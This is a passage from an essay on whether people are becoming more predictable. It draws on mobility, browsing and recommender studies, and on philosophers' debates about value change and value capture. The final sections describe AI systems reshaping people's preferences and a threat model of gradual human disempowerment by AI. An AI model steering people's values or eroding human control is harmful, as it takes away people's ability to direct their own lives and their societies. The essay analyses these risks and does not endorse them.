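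The best real method may fall well short of this upper limit. Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, prove that the best method is also right at least 2^(−S) of the time, where S is the entropy. For 0.8 bits, that is 57%. People with the same entropy can therefore differ a lot in how often a perfect method would guess right. Suppose a woman is always at home during a fixed fifth of the day, and in each remaining hour tosses a coin to choose between two places. Her entropy is 0.8 bits, and a perfect method would be right 60% of the time. For someone else with 0.8 bits, it could be right 93% of the time.

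### Routine without recommenders

Chaoming Song and colleagues introduced this approach in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), the source of the figures of 64 places and 0.8 bits. They used three months of phone company records, which note the nearest tower whenever somebody uses a phone. From about 10 million customers, they picked 50,000 who called often enough, then dropped 5,000 whose records had too many gaps. A typical user's location was still unknown for about 70% of hours, so they had to estimate the entropy that complete records would have given.

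The upper limit on predictability was close to 93% for nearly everyone. People who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten. Simply guessing the place where a user was most often found at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night.

Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, found a ceiling of 88% on how accurately the movements of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire could be predicted. Models that predicted each person's next location from their recent ones reached 87%. People in both studies were predictable largely because they slept at home and returned to the same few places.

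The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes research which found that the times and places of face-to-face encounters followed strong patterns, but that it was much harder to predict whom somebody would meet next.

Web browsing is less predictable than movement. Kulshrestha and colleagues analysed the browsing of 1,455 Germans in October 2018 and estimated that the site a user would be on in the next minute could be predicted at most 85% of the time, on average. When they excluded the minutes in which people stayed on the same site, this ceiling fell to about 60% or 70%, depending on how they treated short visits.

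The minute-by-minute figure could rise even if people moved between sites in the same way as before. The guess "same site as before" is right half the time if every visit lasts two minutes, and 95% of the time if every visit lasts 20 minutes. Kulshrestha and colleagues found that people who spent longer browsing were more predictable (a correlation of 0.40). So a feed that keeps people on a site longer can make them look more predictable, even if nobody can tell where they will go when they leave.

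A person can also look more predictable without changing, because a company has learned more about her friends. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) estimated how accurately an ideal method could guess the next word in a Twitter user's posts. From the user's own earlier posts, the maximum accuracy was mostly between 40% and 70%, and it was about the same from the posts of eight or nine of the user's most frequent contacts. Posts by random users, or by people writing at the same time, were less informative.

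### Why the ceilings mislead for feeds

Fano's inequality works acceptably for someone who moves among a few dozen places, but badly for a shop or streaming service with a huge catalogue. If a viewer picks at random from eight favourite programmes, her entropy is 3 bits, and no method can guess her next choice correctly more than 12.5% of the time.

| Programmes in the catalogue | Fano ceiling | True best accuracy |
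|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 12.5% |

If the service grew from 10 programmes to 10,000 while she kept to her eight favourites, a researcher who compared the ceilings would conclude that she had become far more predictable. Xu and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation where the ceiling rose with the number of items even though they held the true best accuracy constant. They recommend using the floor, 2^(−S), because it doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue. For this viewer it gives exactly 12.5%.

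Xu and colleagues also trained 18 recommendation models on 11 public datasets and recorded the best result for each dataset. On a million film ratings, the best model predicted the next film correctly 6.8% of the time, and a list of 20 guesses included it 39% of the time. For a grocery shop, the figures were 0.9% and 13%. Students working through exercises were easier to predict, at 41% and 73% for an algebra course, presumably because the course largely set the order. Several of these datasets are more than ten years old and none was used to measure a trend, so they are weak evidence about today's feeds. They do show that someone with very regular days can still be hard to predict when choosing a film.

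Users who mostly chose popular items were easier to predict than those who preferred obscure ones. This suggests that popularity bias could make people more predictable by moving them towards items that a model already predicts. But the comparison is between different users, so it doesn't show that any of them changed.

People still know things about their own tastes that recommenders miss. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's guesses about how they would rate a film with the ratings they later gave. When the guess and the rating were at least 30 days apart, their correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for predictions from matrix factorisation and 0.44 for those from the film site MovieLens. People's advantage was less clear for ranking films. With gaps of at least 90 days, the recommenders trained for the study ranked films more accurately than people's own guesses did,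 though only 27 people had enough ratings to be included.

### Predicting how lives turn out

It is much harder to predict how someone's life will go. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict outcomes for American children at age 15 from thousands of facts collected between birth and age nine. The data covered 4,242 families, and the six outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

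The organisers scored predictions by R², the share of the variation between families that a prediction accounts for. A team that predicted the average for everybody would score about zero. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning models were barely more accurate than a simple model with four variables. Three of the variables described the mother, and the fourth was usually an earlier measure of the outcome.

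This doesn't contradict the phone studies. A phone company has thousands of recent records of a person's routine movements, while the teams had to predict events six years ahead that may happen once or not at all. An eviction can depend on a landlord's decision or a lost job that no survey of the child at nine could record. The challenge was also a single measurement, so it can't show whether lives are becoming more or less predictable. But it is evidence against any general claim that enough data and computing power make people predictable.

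### Better models of people

Since then, language models have made some kinds of behaviour easier to predict. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, an existing language model trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did.

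As with any test on stored records, these gains can't come from a change in people, because Centaur and the older models predicted the same choices.

Other gains come from more information about each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The model's answers matched the participants' about 69% of the time. Participants matched their own answers about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The headline accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. With only demographic facts in place of the interview, this relative accuracy was about 71%.

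Dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency is a fair way to judge the simulation, but it would hide a change in how predictable people are. If in ten years people repeated 90% of their answers and the simulations matched 76.5%, people would have become more consistent and easier to simulate, but the relative score would still be 85%. Using such simulations to track changes in people therefore requires the unadjusted figures.

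### Sameness that began before feeds

Direct measurements of predictability over time are scarce, but there are many long-run figures on whether people have become more conventional. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni collected many of them in *The Decline of Deviance* (2025), an essay on his blog, Experimental History. He argues that people now do fewer unusual things, good and bad, and that most of these declines began too early for the internet to have caused them.

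| Trend, mostly in the United States | When it began, roughly | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people move house | Mid-1980s | – |
| Fewer teenage pregnancies | Early 1990s | – |
| Less crime | 1990s | Down by half in thirty years |
| Fewer high school students drink | After the mid-1990s | Down by more than half |
| Fewer high school students have tried cannabis | Late 1990s | From almost 50% to 30% |
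| More sequels and spin-offs among top-grossing films | About 2000 | From about 25% to 75% |
| Websites settle on one look | 2010s | – |

In Experimental History's *The Decline of Deviance 2* (2026), Mastroianni points out that most Americans didn't have broadband until 2007 or smartphones until around 2012, and that Instagram launched in 2010. Some services began ranking their feeds even later, and Instagram showed posts in date order until 2016. The declines in moving house, crime and teenage drinking began earlier, so feeds can't have started them, though they could have prolonged them or sped them up. Feeds could have started the convergence of websites. Mastroianni thinks the internet accelerated some of these trends, because a successful style now spreads everywhere before anyone has time to develop an alternative.

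Some of these trends do make people easier to predict. In 1995 about half of American high school students drank, so guessing whether a particular student did involved one bit of uncertainty, the most a yes-or-no question can have. Today the share is probably below a quarter, and even at a quarter the uncertainty would be 0.81 bits. Most people would welcome this kind of predictability, and it didn't require anyone to optimise anything.

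Other trends run the opposite way. Baby names have become more varied, so a new baby's name is harder to guess. In a survey that Mastroianni cites, older Americans strongly preferred the music of their own youth, while the youngest adults were almost equally likely to name the 1980s, 1990s, 2000s or 2010s. Age has become a worse guide to musical taste, perhaps because streaming put every decade's music within reach. (Young people's tastes may also settle as they get older.)

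Mastroianni's main explanation is that people are richer and safer, and so have more to lose. It fits some puzzling facts, such as teenagers using less cannabis even though it is easier to buy and they consider it less risky. But prosperity alone doesn't explain the timing of the change, because Americans were also getting richer in the 1960s and 1970s, when many of the cults on his list began and crime was rising.

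There are other possible causes. Mass media can make people alike without personalisation, since everyone in a country with three television channels chooses from the same three programmes. Trade gives companies a reason to sell one product everywhere, and Mastroianni describes film studios editing out details that might put off viewers in some countries. City life might impose common timetables, although Song and colleagues found no significant difference between town and countryside in how predictable people's movements were. More than one of these causes could be operating, and national figures can't separate their effects.

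### A test that could settle the question

A simple first step would be to repeat an old measurement. Kulshrestha and colleagues published their code and an anonymised copy of their 2018 data, so another team could recruit a similar panel of Germans today and run the same analysis. The team would need to match the panels by age, because users aged 35 to 44 were less predictable than most other age groups.

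The result would show whether browsing had become more regular, but not why. Someone who used to visit five websites to plan a holiday may now ask a chatbot, so her browsing record would look simpler even if her holidays were as adventurous as before. The panel also covered only desktop computers, which people may now use for different things.

To find the cause, researchers would have to assign exposure at random. They could recruit a new group of adults every year for five years, with the same mix of ages each time. Half of each group would use their apps with ranked feeds, and the other half would see posts from accounts they had chosen, in date order. Every year, the researchers would apply the same prediction method to the same amount of data from each person.

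Researchers should keep the prediction method fixed but refit the model every year to equal numbers of people from each half. *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (2025) compared library loans in different months from 2020 to 2024 and found that the further apart two months were, the more the borrowing generally differed. A model fitted to one year's loans therefore gets worse at predicting later ones unless somebody retrains it. If researchers kept using the first year's model, everyone would seem to become less predictable as new books and films appeared.

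Comparing the two halves would then remove the effect of whatever influences both. For example, the average surprise per choice might fall from 2.0 bits to 1.7 among people with ranked feeds, and from 2.0 to 1.9 among the rest. The 0.1-bit fall in both groups could have any cause, including prosperity or a change in what is on offer, but the feeds would account for the further 0.2-bit fall among people who have them.

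What the researchers try to predict matters as much as how they predict it. If they predicted clicks inside the feed, they would mostly learn what the feed had offered. It would be better to predict what people choose from a common menu of films, articles and meals, shown in random order without recommendations, after a few weeks in which nobody used a ranked feed. The menu would need to stay the same size and equally varied from year to year for the entropy figures to be comparable.

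Entropy can also miss a change in the kind of choices people make. *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (2013) gives the example of a shopper who keeps discovering new shops and one who spreads her purchases over five favourites. Both have high entropy, so if a feed turned the first shopper into the second, entropy might barely change. Researchers should also count how often people try something new. They could also ask participants to predict their own ratings. A person whose tastes had become simpler might be better at this, whatever software the researchers used.

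The number of participants is manageable. If the surprise varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 bit, about 6,300 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 bits. The experiment on X's algorithm in 2023 kept almost 5,000 people for seven weeks. Assigning whole towns or schools would reduce how much friends in different halves told each other about what they saw in their feeds, but it would require many more people. Researchers would also have to keep measuring people who gave up on their assigned feed, so that they didn't mistake a change in who was left for a change in the people themselves.

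Keeping people on an assigned feed for years would be harder than recruiting them. Companies would also keep changing their ranking systems during the study, so it would measure the effect of feeds as they changed over those five years. A separate comparison would be needed to test whether systems that optimise for the long term have a larger effect than myopic ones.

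## When is greater predictability a harm?

Much of ordinary life depends on people being predictable. Drivers keep to one side of the road, friends turn up when they promised to, and two offices can exchange files because both use the same format. Predictable people make it easier for others to plan, just as predictable laws do. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) criticises the way scores and rankings take over people's values, but accepts that some projects, such as cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, go best when many people pursue one precisely defined target.

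People can also become predictable by finding out what suits them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs he could do with control, and came home happy. Anyone who knew this could better guess which climb he would choose next. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored.

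Suppose a woman who used to divide her listening evenly among five genres now plays only folk. The uncertainty about the genre of her next song has fallen from 2.32 bits to zero. This drop is the same whether she explored widely and settled on folk or her music app stopped offering anything else. The main objections to greater predictability concern differences like this, which the drop in uncertainty doesn't measure.

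### Who directed the change?

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it happened, without asking whether the new values are better. She treats a change as illegitimate if the person couldn't direct or correct it, or was seriously hindered from doing so.

Ammann's examples are people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he liked. A woman joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, but only the woman's change is illegitimate. Ammann also describes someone who becomes obsessed after a recommender shows them a lot of jazz videos, and finds this case ambiguous.

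Similarly, the folk listener can still correct the change if she knows that the app has narrowed its suggestions and can easily widen them again. If she never sees what the app leaves out, she has no reason to try.

Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some good changes, because she would rather miss those than risk much worse ones. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that turned everyone in the world against war, because nobody would have had a say in the change. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she adds that AI systems shouldn't prevent legitimate changes either. An app that hid folk music to preserve the woman's original five genres would be preventing one.

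The test does not depend on predictability. A feed that secretly gave the woman a craving for constant novelty would fail it just as clearly, even though her next choice of song would be harder to predict.

### When a score replaces a value

Nguyen calls it "value capture" when someone with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals.

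Using a number as a target isn't enough to count as capture, because the person may still decide whether to keep it. For example, someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether she does feel healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't.

Capture can also be voluntary, since many people buy a Fitbit for motivation. Nguyen is undecided about whether capture violates autonomy, partly because even very independent people get many of their values from others. His main argument is that an institution's measures may fit an individual poorly. A large institution needs measures that mean the same thing everywhere and are easy to add up, so it can't let each person adjust them. Someone who adopts such a measure as her own goal gives up the kind of adjustment that made Nguyen happier as a climber.

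Suppose the app tells the woman that she is in the top 1% of folk listeners, and she keeps playing folk to protect her rank, even when it bores her. Before, she would have tried something else when she got bored. But if the app gave her points for every new genre, she might keep switching genres and enjoy it just as little. Value capture can therefore make people either easier or harder to predict.

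### Who gains from the prediction?

Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, objects to what companies do with predictions. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you* (2019), she describes how companies turn records of people's lives into predictions of what they will do, and sell those predictions to other businesses. Competition for better predictions has led the companies to intervene in behaviour as well as monitor it. She told The Intercept (2019) that the companies steer people towards outcomes they want to guarantee to their customers. In her view, this violates a "right to the future tense", meaning people's ability to choose a future and act to bring it about.

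Part of her objection applies even if a company changes nobody's behaviour. She points out that companies know a great deal about people who know little about them, and use that knowledge for others' gain. Suppose half of folk fans would pay up to £50 for a concert ticket and the other half would pay up to £80. A seller that can't tell them apart makes £50 per fan by charging £50, but only £40 per fan by charging £80, because half the fans stay away. So it charges £50, and the keener fans each pay £30 less than they would have been willing to. If the seller can predict what each fan would pay, it charges the keener ones £80 and gets the extra £30 from each of them.

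In this case, being predictable harms the keener fans, although their tastes have not changed. But the harm depends on who uses the prediction. A friend who can guess which concert the woman would enjoy will buy her a better birthday present.

The keener fans would also be safe if a rival sold the same tickets for £50. This supports the writer Cory Doctorow's argument, in his reply to Zuboff on Boing Boing (2020), that the danger comes from big technology companies' monopoly power, not from an AI-enhanced power to brainwash people. The security expert Bruce Schneier blames both, in Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). Competition protects the fans from high prices, but it would protect them less from steering if every rival made its money that way.

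Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, come closest to treating predictability itself as the harm. They think a world of fully predictable and programmable people would be tragic, because those people would perform their lives instead of living them. Being programmable seems to matter more here than being predictable. A man who has eaten the same lunch for thirty years is predictable, but nobody else can decide what he will eat. Frischmann and Selinger use predictability mainly as a warning sign. If people consistently behave like simple machines, they write, we might need to examine the environment those people live in.

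### What other people lose

Scott objects to legibility because central planners discard knowledge that only local people have. Nguyen illustrates this with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each being as much as an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. Acres let a distant official keep accounts, but ten acres might feed one family well and leave another hungry.

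A music app has much more detail about each listener than an official had about each field, which weakens the objection. However, the app mostly records what people play, not why. If the woman plays folk only because it sends her baby to sleep, her listening history may still suggest that she loves folk.

Her narrower listening can also affect other people. Suppose each of 1,000 listeners in a town has a 2% chance of trying an unknown local band in any month, so the band can expect 20 new listeners a month. If the chance falls to 0.2%, the band can expect only two, and may split up before anyone finds out whether it was good. Every listener might be happy with what she plays instead, so asking listeners about their own experiences wouldn't reveal the loss.

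Targets can leave out local detail even when people set them for themselves. Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities departments at his university and wanted it to push for more creative work. The group instead chose targets that successive representatives could track, such as 5% more academic posts. Nguyen calls this "value swamping". He proposes keeping standardised targets for projects that need them, such as action on climate change, and letting individuals and small communities work out their own values in matters like music and family life.

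### Doesn't all culture shape taste?

Parents who sing folk songs to their daughter shape her taste before she is old enough to consent. Frischmann concedes in an interview with The Economist that civilisations "have re-engineered humanity for millennia". If outside influences shape every taste, critics need to explain why an algorithm is a worse influence than a parent, a teacher or a radio station.

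Nguyen argues that good influences leave people room to adapt what they receive. A friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz improvisation. He suspects she would have been very disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in jazz as she did.

A commercial radio station is harder to distinguish from a feed, because it also sells its audience's attention to advertisers. But it plays the same songs to everyone, so it can't work out which sequence will keep a particular listener from switching off. Other listeners also hear what she hears and can complain about it. A teacher does adapt to individual pupils, but a pupil or parent can ask her why she chose a book and expect an answer.

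None of these differences separates every algorithm from every human influence. A father who trains his daughter for tennis championships from the age of four adapts to her closely, is hard for her to escape, and may care more about his own glory than about her. A recommender that explains its choices and lets her reset them might leave her freer. It is therefore more useful to ask what goal an influence serves, and whether the person can see it, question it and escape it.

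Some people reply that past generations engineered people's dislike of being engineered. Frischmann and Selinger agree, but they don't think this makes it easier to decide what kind of world to build for the next generation. They want people to be able to switch off smart systems and to live in surroundings that don't determine in advance what they will want.

### Satisfying preferences that the system shaped

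AI's influence on people's tastes creates a problem for developers who want AI systems to learn what people want and provide it. Suppose the woman's average rating of her music app's choices rises from 6 out of 10 to 9. As with Ammann's meal-ordering assistant, the app may have learned her tastes better, or it may have led her to want only folk, which is easy to supply. The ratings alone don't show whether the app has served her better.

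Her earlier self's opinion doesn't settle the matter. By her old standards, perhaps only folk would deserve a 4. But Nguyen once thought exercise meant burning calories on a treadmill, so his earlier self would have been a poor judge of climbing. Comparing her tastes with those she would have developed without the app ("natural preference shifts") avoids relying on either self, but this baseline has the problems described earlier.

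Frischmann and Selinger recall that the economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem about poverty. A very poor woman with few opportunities may be happy because she has adapted to her circumstances, but society still has a duty to reduce poverty.

Frischmann and Selinger take this to its limit in a thought experiment. The philosopher Robert Nozick had asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them whatever experiences they desired. In Frischmann and Selinger's version, a network of smart systems covers the whole Earth and makes everyone as happy as possible at the lowest cost, so no one has to plug in. Since people adapt to what they have, the cheapest method may be to make them want very little. Frischmann and Selinger would refuse to build such a system because people would have no part in deciding what makes them happy.

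When asked about this case, the philosopher Peter Singer replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy, if we could really achieve it. The disagreement is about what is good for people. If only happiness matters, it makes no difference where the woman's love of folk came from, as long as it makes her as happy as anything else would. But we cannot conclude from a satisfaction score that she is better off if directing her own life also matters.

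Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems designed to do what people intend will tend to change those intentions. In their simulations of simple interactions, an AI that was truthful and didn't coerce anyone could still change people's values drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose making it a separate goal to preserve people's long-term control over their lives, and suggest hard limits on how much AI systems can influence values. But they also think that AI systems rather than humans will increasingly have to judge whether people still have that control. If so, people who had lost it might have no independent way to find out.

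### Could whole societies lose control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern about self-direction from individuals to societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

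If AI systems take over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to provide what people want, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies and governments that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Pressure in one area can also weaken resistance in another, for example when companies that have grown rich from automation lobby against limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and plausibly extinction.

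People's choices of music, meals and religion could stay as unpredictable as ever while having less and less effect on what the economy produces or what governments do.

Kulveit and colleagues also face the problem of shaped preferences. They define a society as "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, but they acknowledge that culture shapes those wants. If an AI-made culture taught people to be content with very little influence, that society would still count as well aligned. They reply that we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. They describe a milder outcome, in which AI systems produce and select most of the culture that people enjoy, as "not obviously bad" in itself. But they worry that people would find it much harder to change course if that culture became harmful.

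One objection is that people can keep political power without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government gets a large income from oil and gas, and the country is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a state that needs hardly anyone, so these examples offer limited reassurance. Both depend on a state that still needs other people to work, staff its offices and serve in its army.

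Another objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them they were losing influence and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because competition still rewards whoever hands the most control to AI. A company whose AI adviser recommended keeping its slower human managers might lose business to one that replaced them. This reply is convincing for a company acting alone but weaker for voters, who can impose the same rule on every company in a country, as they did with limits on working hours. However, voters would have to act while their government still depended on them, and rival countries might not adopt it.
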